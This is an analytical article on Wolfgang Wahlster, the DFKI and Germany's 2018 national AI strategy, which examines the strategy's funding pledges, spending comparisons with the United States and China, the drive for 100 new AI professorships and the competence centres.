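# Wolfgang Wahlster on Germany's national AI strategy and competition with the US and China

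## Wahlster, the DFKI and the 2018 strategy

Wolfgang Wahlster is a German computer scientist. He helped found the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in 1988 and was its chief executive for many years, until February 2019. He also helped name Industrie 4.0, the German programme for digitally networking factories and their machines, and sat on several expert bodies that advised the federal government on technology. Much of his public comment on AI policy concerns the federal "Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz", which the cabinet adopted on 15 November 2018 (the 2018 strategy). The government defended the strategy as an answer to larger rivals. The research ministry argued in a speech to the federal parliament that only close cooperation between research, development and practice would let Germany keep up in the competition between the United States and China (Bundesregierung,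 2019).

Alongside his post at DFKI, Wahlster held a chair at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. DFKI marked the handover of both to Jana Koehler with a symposium on 25 February 2019 (DFKI, 2019), so he was still running the institute while the ministries were preparing the 2018 strategy. He has since advised DFKI as Chief Executive Advisor, according to a profile by Vicomtech, a Spanish research centre on whose advisory committee he sits.

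In *Ansprache des Stiftungsprofessors 2017 beim Fundraising Dinner*, a speech of thanks for an endowed professorship in Mainz, Wahlster (2017) said that he had proclaimed the fourth industrial revolution under the name Industrie 4.0, which dates from 2011. He shared credit for the groundwork with Henning Kagermann and August-Wilhelm Scheer, with whom he had prepared Industrie 4.0 and two later federal projects, on smart services and autonomous systems. They did this in working groups of the Forschungsunion, which advised the government on research, and of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. The 2018 strategy later took the same route from advisory group to federal programme.

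Wahlster's best-documented role in AI policy is his seat on the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems"), the federal expert network on AI that the research ministry founded in 2017. DFKI (2018) reported in its newsletter that about 200 people from research, business, politics and civil society discussed the uses and limits of AI in the network's seven working groups. The research minister, Anja Karliczek, chaired the steering committee together with acatech's president. Two heads of DFKI departments each co-chaired a working group, and four more DFKI scientists were working group members.

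### DFKI's owners and its money

DFKI is a non-profit limited company with public and private partners. *Zur Forschungsförderung Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2018), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lists its shareholders as large companies, medium-sized firms and the states of Rhineland-Palatinate, Bremen and Saarland. The federal research ministry takes part by funding projects. Further money comes from the European Union, the economics ministry, the German Research Foundation and companies that commission development work. According to DFKI, as cited in the report, the federal government, the three states and the industrial shareholders each support a third of its projects, in cash or in kind.

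DFKI receives no basic funding, the regular public grant that an institute gets regardless of which projects it wins. Its spokesman, Karger (2019), described it on a slide as a project business with 1,000 staff, a research volume of €49 million and no basic funding. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages record one longer commitment, a framework contract with the research ministry worth about €30 million from January 2018 to December 2022, or some €6 million a year. DFKI has to keep winning projects for the rest of its funding.

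An institute with this kind of income gains when the federal government spends more on AI research. Wahlster has therefore spoken about research funding as an interested party, first as DFKI's chief executive and then as its adviser. He has been open about promoting German AI research. When the German computer science society honoured him in May 2019, he said the award obliged him to keep working hard for the field in Germany, according to DFKI's *Professor Wahlster als einer der 10 prägenden Köpfe der deutschen KI-Forschung ausgezeichnet* (2019). In the same statement, he called the number of DFKI alumni among the winners proof of the institute's leading position.

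Under the 2018 strategy, DFKI also got a place in the government's planned research network without competing for it, an advantage other institutes did not have. When members of the liberal FDP asked which institutes would belong to the network, the government replied in *Zukunft des geplanten deutsch-französischen Zentrums für Künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2018) that it would include DFKI and only those other centres that had proved themselves in a competition or would do so in a future one. None of this refutes what Wahlster has said about German AI policy, but any claim he bases on DFKI's standing needs support from outside DFKI.

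### His position before the strategy

In a 2015 interview with the IT weekly Computerwoche, Wahlster dismissed the fear that machines might take over. Internet companies were investing heavily in AI, he said, and the field had been through such hype before, first over neural networks and later over expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Each time, popular writers with little scientific standing had raised expectations that the technology could not meet. In the United States, disappointment then led to drastic cuts in research funding, the "AI winters". Germany escaped them, in his account, because its researchers stuck to the facts, did serious basic research and worked with industry to put sensible applications into practice.

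This is plausible for DFKI, since an institute funded partly by industrial contracts has some protection when public funders change their priorities. Testing the claim for Germany as a whole would require funding figures for both countries over several decades, and he gave none. The figures that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reproduce start only in 2009, too late to test what he said about the earlier AI winters, but they show that federal support was not especially steady afterwards. The research ministry's project funding for AI and data science fell from €87.1 million in 2010 to €65.8 million in 2013, then reached €92.4 million in 2017. The low point came just after the 2012 ImageNet competition, which showed how far neural networks had advanced at recognising images.

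A country that stays out of a boom avoids any crash but starts late if the boom lasts, a drawback of caution that Wahlster did not discuss in the interview. In 2015 he thought another bubble was forming, this time around machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from training data instead of hand-written rules. Less than two years later he was a lead author of a report recommending more federal support for machine learning in particular.

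In *Zukunft der Robotik* (2017), a joint press release from acatech and the DFKI, Wahlster said that German AI research played in the world's "top league" and had developed many building blocks for autonomous systems, such as components for pattern recognition, learning and planning. He also cited current model calculations, without naming their source, which predicted that AI would raise German gross value added by more than €1,000 billion by 2035.

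In the Mainz speech two months later, Wahlster called the top league the "Champions League" and gave a different reason for placing Germany in it. He said that DFKI had grown over the past decade into the largest research centre in its field anywhere, and that Germany was therefore playing at that level. The inference is weak because headcount doesn't measure what researchers find out, and the size of one institute is little evidence of a whole country's strength. A country that gathers its AI researchers in one centre will look stronger by this measure than one that spreads them over twenty universities and a dozen companies. Even the premise depends on what counts as a research centre. Vicomtech gives DFKI a higher count of more than 1,500 employees, yet calls it only one of the largest. In February Wahlster had at least pointed to research results, although he didn't compare Germany with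 other countries then either.

In the speech, Wahlster still had doubts about machine learning, but he no longer spoke of a bubble. He said AI based purely on learning was quickly reaching its limits, because it made no sense to have a computer rediscover Maxwell's equations from experiments when one could supply them. He said the field was therefore turning to hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with stored knowledge and rules. He saw the benefit for Germany in building AI into the goods it already exported, from combine harvesters to dishwashers.

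### From the expert forum to the cabinet decision

In its key points of 18 July 2018, the first outline of the strategy, the Bundesregierung (2018) named two outside sources besides the ministries' own preparatory work. One was the set of recommendations delivered in March 2017 by the expert forum on autonomous systems, in which Wahlster had a leading role. The other was a hearing of experts at the Chancellery on 29 May 2018.

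The expert forum belonged to the Hightech-Forum, a 20-member council that advised the government on innovation policy. Its members defined autonomous systems as machines or software that reach a given goal without human control or detailed programming, in factories, on roads and railways, in homes and in places too dangerous for people. Kagermann was the forum's spokesman, and Wahlster headed the working group on enabling technologies. The final report, the Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, has seven authors, and four of the thirteen people who coordinated and edited it came from DFKI. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, Kagermann and the president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large applied research organisation, handed the report to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the CeBIT trade fair.

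Its authors thought that Germany had a good chance of becoming the leading supplier of autonomous systems because of its AI research and its experience in industrial automation. They listed DFKI first among the institutions that made up this research base. They asked for AI funding to be expanded consistently, above all for machine learning, and for joint laboratories where research and industry would bring projects into use. They also wanted the state to strengthen existing institutions, and DFKI stood to benefit from this.

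Much less is on record about the Chancellor's hearing. The automation company Beckhoff, whose managing director was a guest, named the ministers present and said the purpose was to discuss what AI could do for Germany and what difficulties it posed, ahead of a national strategy. Another guest wrote in *At the Chancellor's national summit on artificial intelligence* that the discussion was off the record. No document shows whether Wahlster attended.

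After July the ministries consulted on the key points. They received 109 comments online and held six specialist forums, according to de.digital, a government website on digital policy. The ministers for economic affairs, research and labour then jointly submitted the strategy, and the cabinet adopted it on 15 November. The government planned to present it in detail at its Digital Summit in Nuremberg on 3 and 4 December.

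Wahlster's documented role was in the early stages. He was a lead author of a report that the government used as a foundation, and he sat on the steering committee of a network that the governing parties had chosen in their coalition agreement as the starting point for a national AI research consortium. There is no comparable evidence that he helped write the key points or the strategy itself. The notice on de.digital credits three ministers, along with associations, institutions and businesses in general, and names no outside expert.

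The contents support the same conclusion. The forum's recommendations and the strategy both include support for machine learning and for transfer to industry. They also share a high opinion of German research, since the July key points counted German institutes among the best in the world. But Wahlster was hardly alone in holding these views, and none of the forum's eight recommendations was for new professorships, the strategy's best-known promise. The industry association Bitkom had been calling for at least 40 of them.

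### What the government promised

The government intended to provide about €3 billion by 2025, mainly for research. It expected private investors to match this, for a total of €6 billion, according to the Bundesregierung's *AI*, a web page on the cabinet decision. Bitkom called the public share far too small for the importance the government itself gave AI, but welcomed the plan for at least 100 additional AI professorships as a strong signal. At first, in November 2018, the government promised only to examine with the federal states how to create the professorships. By February 2019 the research ministry was telling parliament that it was setting up 100.

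The government also planned to fund more competence centres, which are AI research centres at universities and institutes. The research ministry had been funding such centres for machine learning since October 2017, with about €30 million set aside until mid-2021. Under the strategy, they were to grow into a national network of at least twelve centres, according to iwd, a German economic news service. DFKI was to be part of the network. The coalition agreement had envisaged a joint centre with France, but this became a virtual network of existing institutes.

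The government planned to help smaller firms use what the researchers produced. The economics minister, Peter Altmaier, promised to send them AI trainers through the government's existing advice centres across the country. The July key points had also mentioned easier access to computing capacity and cloud platforms. The government also planned to double the funding of EXIST, its programme for university start-ups, according to the trade fair Hannover Messe.

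The strategy had 14 goals and twelve fields of action but few numbers by which to judge it. A Berlin think tank, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had criticised earlier federal digital plans for vague aims, and the FDP members asked how the government would measure success this time. The government replied that the criticism did not apply to the new strategy and that AI was developing too fast for detailed output criteria to be of much use at present.

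## Whether Germany spends enough

In 2020 Wahlster said that Germany funded AI research well by international standards. He was speaking in a joint interview with Tanja Rückert, who headed the building technologies division of the engineering company Bosch and sat with him on the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme. The interview, *Was kann KI, was soll KI, was darf KI?*, is undated, but it mentions the Covid-19 pandemic and is part of a progress report that the platform announced in *KI gestalten*, a press release of 1 December 2020.

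When an interviewer asked whether Germany was setting the right course for AI research and development, Wahlster said he thought so, and stressed that basic research needed parallel projects with industry. He spent one sentence on funding, which in the English edition, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Designing Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of society* (2020), calls Germany's financial support for AI research "in a good position in international comparison". He gave no figures, named no country, and did not say whether he meant the €3 billion of 2018 or the €5 billion to which the government was raising it at about that time. No statement by him from 2018 or 2019 about the €3 billion has been found, nor have any figures from him for American or Chinese spending.

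Wahlster's judgement covers public support for research but not investment by companies, including the data centres they build. Some critics of the strategy did count company investment.

### Buying from the most innovative bidder

Wahlster argued that the German state had to take more risk "now and then" when buying, so that new technology came into use quickly, for example in public administration or energy supply. He suggested awarding some future contracts, for instance in urban mobility, to the most innovative project even if another bid was cheaper. He said procurement agencies in the United States and China already worked this way and that innovative AI start-ups often won the contracts.

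A research grant pays a company to develop something, but a contract also gives it a customer and a working installation to show to others. The authority would have bought something anyway, so it takes on only the difference in price and the risk that the new system fails. The proposal fits his view that research funding was adequate, because it changes how the state spends its purchasing budget without requiring a larger research budget.

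Wahlster named no American or Chinese agency, so his comparison is hard to check. German procurement law already lets authorities weigh quality against price, so the obstacle is probably officials' incentives more than the rules. An official who takes the cheapest bid can justify the choice to auditors by pointing to the price. Choosing the most innovative bid requires a judgement that losing bidders can contest, and Wahlster did not say who should make it or by what criteria.

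The German government's *Zwischenbericht Ein Jahr KI-Strategie* (2019), which covers the strategy's first year, lists measures in all twelve fields of action, but none of them changes how authorities award contracts. The closest measure to Wahlster's idea was a contest run by the research ministry. Eleven universities and research institutes had a year to design a chip that would detect irregular heart rhythms in ECG data as accurately, and with as little energy, as possible. The contest rewarded the best design, as Wahlster wanted tenders to do, but it paid for research, and no hospital or authority was buying the chip.

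### The case that €3 billion was too little

The association Bitkom asked for €4 billion for German AI research in *Vier Milliarden Euro für die Forschung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2017), more than a year before the cabinet set its own figure. Bitkom (2018) criticised the federal share as too small on the eve of the cabinet decision, and its president, Achim Berg, put that share at €500 million a year.

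A year later the association was harsher. Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, said that the "modest" €500 million a year had so far had almost no effect, while Americans were discussing a $100 billion programme. Bitkom (2019) asked the government to check whether the strategy was the right size. But the lack of effect after a year could mean that the spending was too small, too slow or badly directed, and only the first calls for a bigger budget. Rohleder complained about all three. He wanted more speed and a focus on autonomous mobility and personalised medicine, and he saw no sense in funding AI generously while restricting the data it needs. He was also comparing an American proposal still under debate with money that Germany had already pledged.

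Others made similar complaints in late 2018. Schimroszik, Shalal and Busvine (2018) reported in Reuters' *Germany seeks European cooperation on artificial intelligence* that researchers, entrepreneurs and investors had faulted the plan for lacking the vision and cash to sustain German industrial strength. Michael Feindt, a professor in Karlsruhe who had founded Blue Yonder, which makes AI software for retailers, called the €3 billion a good start but "not very much" in DW's *Germany tries to catch up on AI* (2018). He said Microsoft or Google invested far more in AI in a single year, so nobody should expect Germany suddenly to compete with the United States and China. The engineers' association VDI also pointed to efforts abroad and wanted three times the sum, or about €9 billion.

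The Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *Helmholtz begrüßt die neue Strategie der Bundesregierung zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018) was much more favourable. The association of large research centres, which might receive some of the funding, said the strategy would make Germany more attractive for research.

An opinion piece in the business daily Handelsblatt questioned the emphasis on research money. It called such funding important but argued that strong research alone would not turn Germany from a latecomer into a leader, and that the scramble for grants was distracting people from the wider task of building an AI economy. This is close to Wahlster's reasoning on procurement, though the piece also said that DFKI was no longer the undisputed national champion.

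### Counting the same money in different ways

Even for Germany, figures for annual AI spending vary. The pledge ran from the 2019 budget to the end of 2025, which averages about €430 million a year over seven years, somewhat less than Bitkom's figure. For 2019 alone, the government had announced about €500 million, according to iwd's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019). But Schimroszik and colleagues, citing Handelsblatt, report that the government put that year's spending at only €356 million in reply to a parliamentary question. *Germany lags on AI* (Kinkartz, 2019) reported at the end of 2019 that the financial plan up to 2023 contained just €1 billion and that politicians were still debating where the rest should come from. Over five years, that €1 billion would average €200 million a year.

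Any of these sums was a large increase on past spending. Even €356 million was almost four times the research ministry's project funding for AI and data science in 2017, although the new figure covers the whole federal government. Older totals are less reliable than they look. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that the ministry spent "over €500 million" on AI in 30 years, yet the yearly figures they reproduce for AI and data science add up to about €700 million for 2009 to 2017 alone. The ministry's statistics had no separate category for AI. A search of the federal funding database found ten programmes under "Künstliche Intelligenz" and 62 under "Industrie 4.0". Because the categories are so loosely defined, a government can report considerably higher AI spending by relabelling existing programmes.

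Comparing countries adds further problems. *Staatliche Investitionen in KI*, a Plattform Lernende Systeme chart compiled when the strategy was new, lists €3 billion for Germany, $11 billion for the United States and about $5.8 billion for China. The German sum was worth $3.4 billion at the time, which puts Germany third.

The three totals measure different things, however. The American total is a rough estimate and includes about $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent in 2017 alone on AI and related fields such as big data. China's consists of $2 billion for AI and robotics, $1.68 billion for intelligent infrastructure and $2.1 billion for an AI park, and the period it covers is unclear beyond three phases between 2020 and 2030. Germany's total covers seven years.

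Yearly sums are a fairer basis for comparison. If China's money is spread evenly over the eleven years from 2020 to 2030, it comes to about $530 million a year, against $490 million for Germany. For the United States, Kinkartz gives $1.5 billion a year in government money for AI research and development, which is closer to the German programme than the Pentagon's big-data budget is. Germany is still third on this basis, but only just behind China. On these figures, Germany spends the most per person, with a population of roughly 83 million, compared with 330 million in the United States and 1.4 billion in China.

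Germany overtakes China if the matching investment that the German government hoped for is included. That comparison is hardly fair, because it leaves out private money and city funds in China. Tianjin alone had a €12.8 billion fund for AI, according to Kinkartz, more than four times the whole German pledge. With that fund included, China is ahead of the United States.

| What is counted | Germany | United States | China | Order |
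|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public total, periods ignored | $3.4 billion | $11 billion | $5.8 billion | US, China, Germany |
| The same, with Germany's hoped-for matching money | $6.8 billion | $11 billion | $5.8 billion | US, Germany, China |
| The same, with Tianjin's fund and no matching money | $3.4 billion | $11 billion | about $20 billion | China, US, Germany |
| Public money per year | $0.49 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.53 billion | US, China, Germany |
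| Public money per year and inhabitant | $5.90 | $4.50 | $0.40 | Germany, US, China |

Wahlster's sentence is therefore defensible if he meant public research money relative to a country's size, and if the government paid what it had pledged. The €356 million planned for 2019 comes to $4.90 per inhabitant, slightly more than in the United States. The €200 million a year in the financial plan comes to $2.70, well below the US figure. In absolute terms, he was wrong about the United States on every measure in the table.

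Which measure matters depends on what the money is for. The cost of research posts and projects rises with the number of researchers, so spending per inhabitant is a reasonable measure of a country's effort, but a large AI model costs a small country as much as a big one. ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre, later estimated that training one costs between €30 million and several hundred million. At the upper end, a single training run could use most of a year's money under the original pledge. Feindt's comparison with Microsoft and Google is little help in judging whether the German state was less generous than other states, but it was a fair warning about who would be able to afford such models.

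### From €3 billion to €5 billion

In December 2020 the cabinet updated the strategy and raised the planned sum to €5 billion, still to the end of 2025. The additional money came from the government's pandemic stimulus packages, according to the Plattform Lernende Systeme progress report that carried Wahlster's interview. The new total averaged about €710 million a year. If the government spent all of the extra €2 billion from 2021 onwards, it added an average of €400 million a year over the five remaining years. The new total was above the €4 billion that Bitkom had asked for in 2017, but little more than half of what VDI wanted.

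The government was looking for ways to support the economy during the pandemic, and AI was one of several areas it put money into. The increase therefore does not show that the critics were right about the original sum.

How much the German government actually spent is unclear. In November 2019 it reported that 33 AI trainers were working in advice centres for smaller firms and that it had nearly doubled the budget of the start-up programme EXIST, but it gave no total for the year. In 2023 and 2024, the three responsible ministries reviewed how far they had carried out the strategy, according to the OECD. The government does not seem to have published a final account for 2019 to 2025, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the €5 billion reached researchers and companies.

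The best partial figure comes from the research ministry (BMBF). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page on its 2023 AI action plan, the ministry said it planned to invest more than €1.6 billion during the legislative period. Over a normal four-year term, this is about €400 million a year, more than four times the ministry's project funding in 2017. The figure is again a plan, and it excludes other ministries' money.

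Complaints about funding continued nonetheless. The KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of German AI companies, welcomed the ministry's investment but said that the digital budgets of several ministries were chronically short of money. According to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, a group of holders of Humboldt professorships, which the German state funds to bring leading researchers from abroad, called in September 2023 for more investment in AI to secure the country's technological independence.

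### The sums of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. The EU followed in February with InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative intended partly to fund "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. When Lüber (2025) asked in *We are at the very forefront of research* whether Europe could now keep up, Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, called the European figures "pretty impressive".

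Both sums should be read as cautiously as those of 2018. Stargate is a private plan, and InvestAI combines public money with private investment that the EU hopes to attract. Shortly afterwards, the European Commission itself committed far less, with €1.3 billion by 2027 for AI, cybersecurity and digital skills combined, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, a collection of statements by members of the network.

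ATHENE estimates that annual investment in AI research, development and infrastructure in the United States has reached several hundred billion euros. Most of this money comes from companies. The centre puts China somewhat behind and says France, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states are sharply increasing their investment. The German government does not seem to have published a comparable federal total for 2026. Even the average of €710 million a year under the enlarged strategy would be well below one per cent of the American sum.

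No federal research budget could match that private spending, and comparing the two again mixes public with private money. But private money now pays for the computing capacity that research into large models depends on. Where companies build little of it, public budgets have to fund the shortfall or researchers have to rent capacity from abroad. Ranking high in public research funding is therefore less of an advantage than it was in 2020.

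Marius Lindauer, a professor of machine learning in Hannover, says in the same collection that Germany invests less in AI research and infrastructure than the United States and China, and that research investment must rise significantly. Like Wahlster, he complains that Germany is averse to risk, but he takes the opposite view on spending.

In his own contribution to *AI in Europe*, which dates from 2025 or later, Wahlster doubts that the largest sums are necessary. He writes that small language models, which have far fewer parameters and usually serve a limited field, need several orders of magnitude less energy, often without performing worse in specific applications. He thinks such systems challenge the assumption that bigger is always better and that more specialised hardware is therefore needed. If he is right, German industry can get much of what it needs from AI on a modest budget.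 However, he still considers large models the best choice for systems that answer questions on any subject. His contribution gives no sums, does not mention Stargate or InvestAI, and neither repeats nor withdraws his judgement of 2020.

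## Professorships, centres and young researchers

In its 2018 strategy, the federal government promised people as well as money, above all 100 additional AI professorships. Wahlster welcomed them in February 2019, when he handed over his posts in Saarbrücken. In a statement printed in DFKI's newsletter, he counted the professorships and the government's plan to strengthen basic research at the AI centres among the best omens for DFKI's continued success. He counted the companies that wanted to become shareholders and the federal states that wanted a DFKI site among them too. He was welcoming plans the government had already made, which is weaker than calling for them. He did not say in the statement how many professors Germany needed or in which subjects.

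Wahlster called for "tandem projects" with industry in the 2020 interview by Rückert and Wahlster. Researchers would plan these projects at the same time as their basic research. A company in such a project does not have to wait for published results, and its problems can influence the research while it is under way. He also wanted more AI teaching for the general public, so that company founders and medium-sized firms could learn what the technology offers.

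### The AI Grid

By 2024 Wahlster was mainly concerned about a shortage of specialists. In an interview published by the AI Grid (2024), he said that more than 100,000 IT positions in Germany could not be filled and that the country had to draw on talent everywhere, not only in cutting-edge research. The AI Grid is a network for master's and doctoral students that Wahlster initiated and chairs. The idea came from Ute Bernhardt, head of the AI department at the federal research ministry. Wahlster and his team developed the details, and the ministry funded it.

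Members stay at their own universities. The Grid gives each of them a well-known professor as a mentor, in addition to their official supervisor. Mentors answer specialist questions, suggest literature and important conferences, and introduce members to their own contacts. Wahlster also arranged exchanges with the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. After their doctorate, members can apply for a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) to work at these institutes.

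Wahlster expects members to learn a field of application besides AI, because someone who builds AI for hospitals or farms has to speak the language of medicine or agriculture. They choose their topics freely, but he wants them to consider where they have a chance in Germany, for example in industrial AI.

The Grid aimed to support about 250 people by 2025. In his contribution to the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection, which apparently dates from late 2025, Wahlster puts the number at over 300, so the Grid exceeded its target. But mentoring does not create doctoral posts, and most of these people would presumably have written their theses anyway. Wahlster does not say how many stayed in Germany or took AI into industry, which would be more useful to know.

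Wahlster said Germany had lacked an open network of this kind, but other programmes did overlap with it. The federal government also funds the Konrad Zuse Schools, where mentors from universities and business help train AI students at three selected institutions and their partners, according to a press release distributed by the science news service idw. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, started a doctoral programme at the end of 2020. At a Science Media Center briefing (2021) for journalists, Kersting said he could not understand why it had to do so without federal support. If the Grid is as open as Wahlster describes, its advantage is that students outside the selected institutions can join.

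### How the government reached 100

Germany's federal government cannot create professorships itself. The states and their universities set them up and choose their subjects, so the federal government can only offer money. Germany already had 192 professorships with an AI focus in February 2019, and universities were planning 22 more, according to a study cited by the Bundesregierung (2019). Three months later, the government was still preparing its measures. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Dinge bei der Schaffung von 100 zusätzlich neuen Professuren* (2019) shows that it could not say how many of the new posts universities had filled.

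The government eventually used three routes:

- Humboldt professorships for researchers from abroad, worth up to €5 million each, were to supply 30 of the posts by 2024.
- The competence centres were to add professorships as they received permanent funding.
- General programmes open to every subject also paid for some AI posts. One was the tenure-track programme of 2016, which funds 1,000 junior posts that can become permanent.

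In September 2020 Karliczek, the research minister, told a parliamentary commission that universities had filled 28 AI professorships. The opposition party AfD objected that 15 of these came from the tenure-track programme, which was older than the strategy, and that one of the others was a chair in civil law and IT law. The government confirmed the 15 in its *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, but replied that the strategy was a framework for both existing and future programmes. It argued that leaving out successful older programmes would distort the picture.

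That is a fair description of all state support for AI, but the strategy had promised *additional* professorships. The tenure-track programme would have funded junior professors even without an AI strategy, and some of them would surely have worked on AI. At most 13 of the 28 therefore look like results of the strategy.

*Ready, Set, Research!*, an article in the magazine of the engineering association VDE, reports that the programme of 100 professorships was announced as complete in May 2022 (Schmitz-Kuhl, 2022). If both counts are right, universities filled 72 posts in 20 months after filling 28 in the first 22. Some acceleration is plausible, since appointments that began in 2019 would have come through by then, but counting posts more broadly could also have raised the total. Only 15 of the 100 were at the university competence centres, mostly in Munich and Tübingen. The article's text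 does not support its subheading, "Only 15 of 100 AI professorships filled".

A higher figure appeared later in Regensburger Nachrichten, which used the heading "150 additional AI professorships" for its report on a government answer from the legislative period that began in 2021. The heading does not make clear whether universities had filled all of them. The government does not seem to have published a newer count by December 2026, so the number of people who took up new AI chairs because of the strategy remains unknown.

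Bavaria has a separate €600 million programme, also for 100 AI professorships. It awarded the first 50 to particular places, including 22 to Munich, and planned to award the rest by competition in spring 2022, according to Hannover Messe.

### Why hiring was slow

In *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for the association Bitkom, Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020) explained the delay while it was happening. The federal government first had to agree with the states on the money, equipment and subject of most posts. After a university advertised a post, filling it took at least a year even when the process went smoothly, and many procedures failed for lack of suitable applicants. Around the time of the cabinet decision, 15 existing AI professorships were already vacant. Researchers in the United States could start in industry on $300,000 to $500,000 a year, often with better laboratories and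 more freedom.

Filling a post did not always add a professor either. One of the first two Humboldt professorships for AI went to a researcher in Tübingen whose appointment was settled before the strategy appeared. The foundation had moved him to the new programme. Huber and colleagues also expected existing professors to apply for the new chairs and often win them because of their experience. Each such move leaves a vacancy at another university, so the national total does not rise until someone fills it.

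The competence centres could not advertise permanent posts until their permanent funding began in July 2022, and only Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg had the money and political will to go ahead earlier. Katharina Morik, who led the centre in Dortmund and Bonn, told Schmitz-Kuhl that a place needs good researchers to attract others. That helps explain why Munich and Tübingen pulled ahead.

### What counts as an AI professor

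Three months after the cabinet decision, Kersting, Peters and Rothkopf (2019) pointed out in *Was ist eine Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz?* that the strategy did not define an AI professorship. The three Darmstadt professors proposed judging chairs much as appointment committees do, by where the holder publishes. Ideally, an AI professor publishes in conferences and journals that cover the whole field, where the work competes with research from every other branch of AI. They named five, including the AAAI conference. In their view, someone who publishes only in one branch's outlets is better described as a professor of that branch, or of "AI for X", and a committee should check how closely the research relates to AI.

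This would exclude the chair in IT law, but it causes a problem for machine learning, the branch behind the current boom. Kersting and colleagues list an h5-index for each outlet, the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. NeurIPS, a specialised machine learning conference, scores 134 and AAAI 69. A researcher who published solely at NeurIPS would be doing some of the most cited work in AI and would still be a doubtful case. Kersting and colleagues warn, however, that no such measure is reliable on its own and that reviewers have to read the work.

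Morik wanted professors who develop new AI methods, not "hyphenated" professors from other disciplines who only use them. Huber and colleagues, by contrast, recommended placing some of the 100 chairs in electrical engineering, medicine or law, partly because important ideas in machine learning come from outside computer science.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Morik's suits a country short of people who can teach and advance AI itself, while the wider one suits the government's stated aim of anchoring AI broadly at universities. The two should not be mixed, because Bitkom's own count of about 200 existing professors included only university chairs whose main subject was AI, and adding law chairs to that base exaggerates the growth. No statement by Wahlster on this dispute has been found. The AI Grid's ideal member, an AI specialist who also knows an application, would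 fit either definition.

### Bitkom's case that professors are not enough

Huber and colleagues argued that Germany needed more than additional professorships to compete at the top level. They described a German professor as mostly a research manager who teaches, sits on committees, reviews papers and applies for grants. Staff do most of the research, and a professor without staff achieves little.

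Much of the money for staff comes from competitive grants. In one AI competition run by the economics ministry, more than 130 groups applied and 16 won. The authors expected professors to spend even more time on failed applications, with 100 more of them applying and budgets growing more slowly. They proposed tying new chairs to regional clusters such as Cyber Valley around Tübingen and allowing professors to work part-time in companies.

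The argument depends on grant budgets not keeping pace. Bitkom's warning still applied even after funding was increased to €5 billion a few months later, because researchers could not hire staff with money that had not left the ministries. By September 2021, the government had spent only €346.5 million of the almost €3.5 billion already in ministry budgets, according to figures Schmitz-Kuhl cites.

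### The competence centres

Germany has five university-based competence centres: BIFOLD in Berlin, the Lamarr Institute in Dortmund and Bonn, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and centres in Munich and Tübingen. DFKI is the sixth member of the network. The strategy had envisaged at least twelve.

An international panel assessed the centres' expansion plans favourably in June 2019, and the government decided to double their project funding by 2022. Since 1 July 2022 the federal government and the five host states have funded the university centres permanently, with €100 million a year in total, according to idw. Schmitz-Kuhl gives €50 million a year, which is consistent with idw's figure if it covers only the federal half. Baden-Württemberg's science ministry (2022) put Tübingen's share at almost €20 million, about a fifth of the €100 million. In 2020 the federal budget for the centres was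 €23.7 million.

Permanent funding allowed the centres to recruit. ScaDS.AI planned up to twelve new professorships and a Humboldt professorship, according to TU Dresden (2022). No later funding total for the five centres has been found, so it is unclear whether the €100 million has risen with wages and computing prices since 2022.

The centres' leaders disagreed about how closely the centres should work together. Karliczek had set up a coordination office and put Morik in charge, but Morik complained that it was underfunded. She thought personal contacts between professors would not be enough to run large-scale AI research. In her later contribution to the Plattform Lernende Systeme collection, she wants centres to exchange students and lectures, share code and data, and have access to several kinds of computers for experiments.

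Klaus-Robert Müller, co-director of BIFOLD, replied that he had always exchanged information with colleagues and that some competition between centres could stimulate research. He was more worried about funding, since colleagues in Montreal received at least ten times as much. He still agreed that a coordinated approach and a common public image would help.

Competition is easier to defend in research than in hiring. Two groups that pursue rival ideas may both learn something, but when Dortmund hires a professor from Dresden, Germany has no more professors than before. Morik's case is therefore strongest for recruitment from abroad and for expensive computers, which the centres could share.

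### Applied and basic research

DFKI carries out 90 per cent of its projects in close cooperation with industrial partners, according to Schmitz-Kuhl. Wahlster built this model, and his successor, Jana Koehler, defended it in 2019 by pointing out that practical problems also lead to interesting basic research. Thomas Sattelberger, then the FDP's research spokesman, called DFKI a dinosaur in 2021, "sluggish and hardly innovative", and complained that it concentrated on prototypes and did not bring them to market.

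The university centres start with research. Matthias Bethge, who directs the Tübingen centre, argued at the Science Media Center briefing that a country first needs a technological lead, and must attract creative top researchers to get one. In his view, an environment where they can turn ideas into products comes after that. His group worked on recognising objects from very few example images. A spin-off now uses the technique to find defective parts in factories, where pictures of defects are often scarce.

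His example shows that basic research can reach a factory without a tandem project, though one success is little evidence of how often this happens. Antonio Krüger, who succeeded Koehler as DFKI's director, argued at the same briefing for breadth as well as excellence. He said that useful AI systems consist of many components besides machine learning, and that good university teaching across the subject was one reason for Germany's strength.

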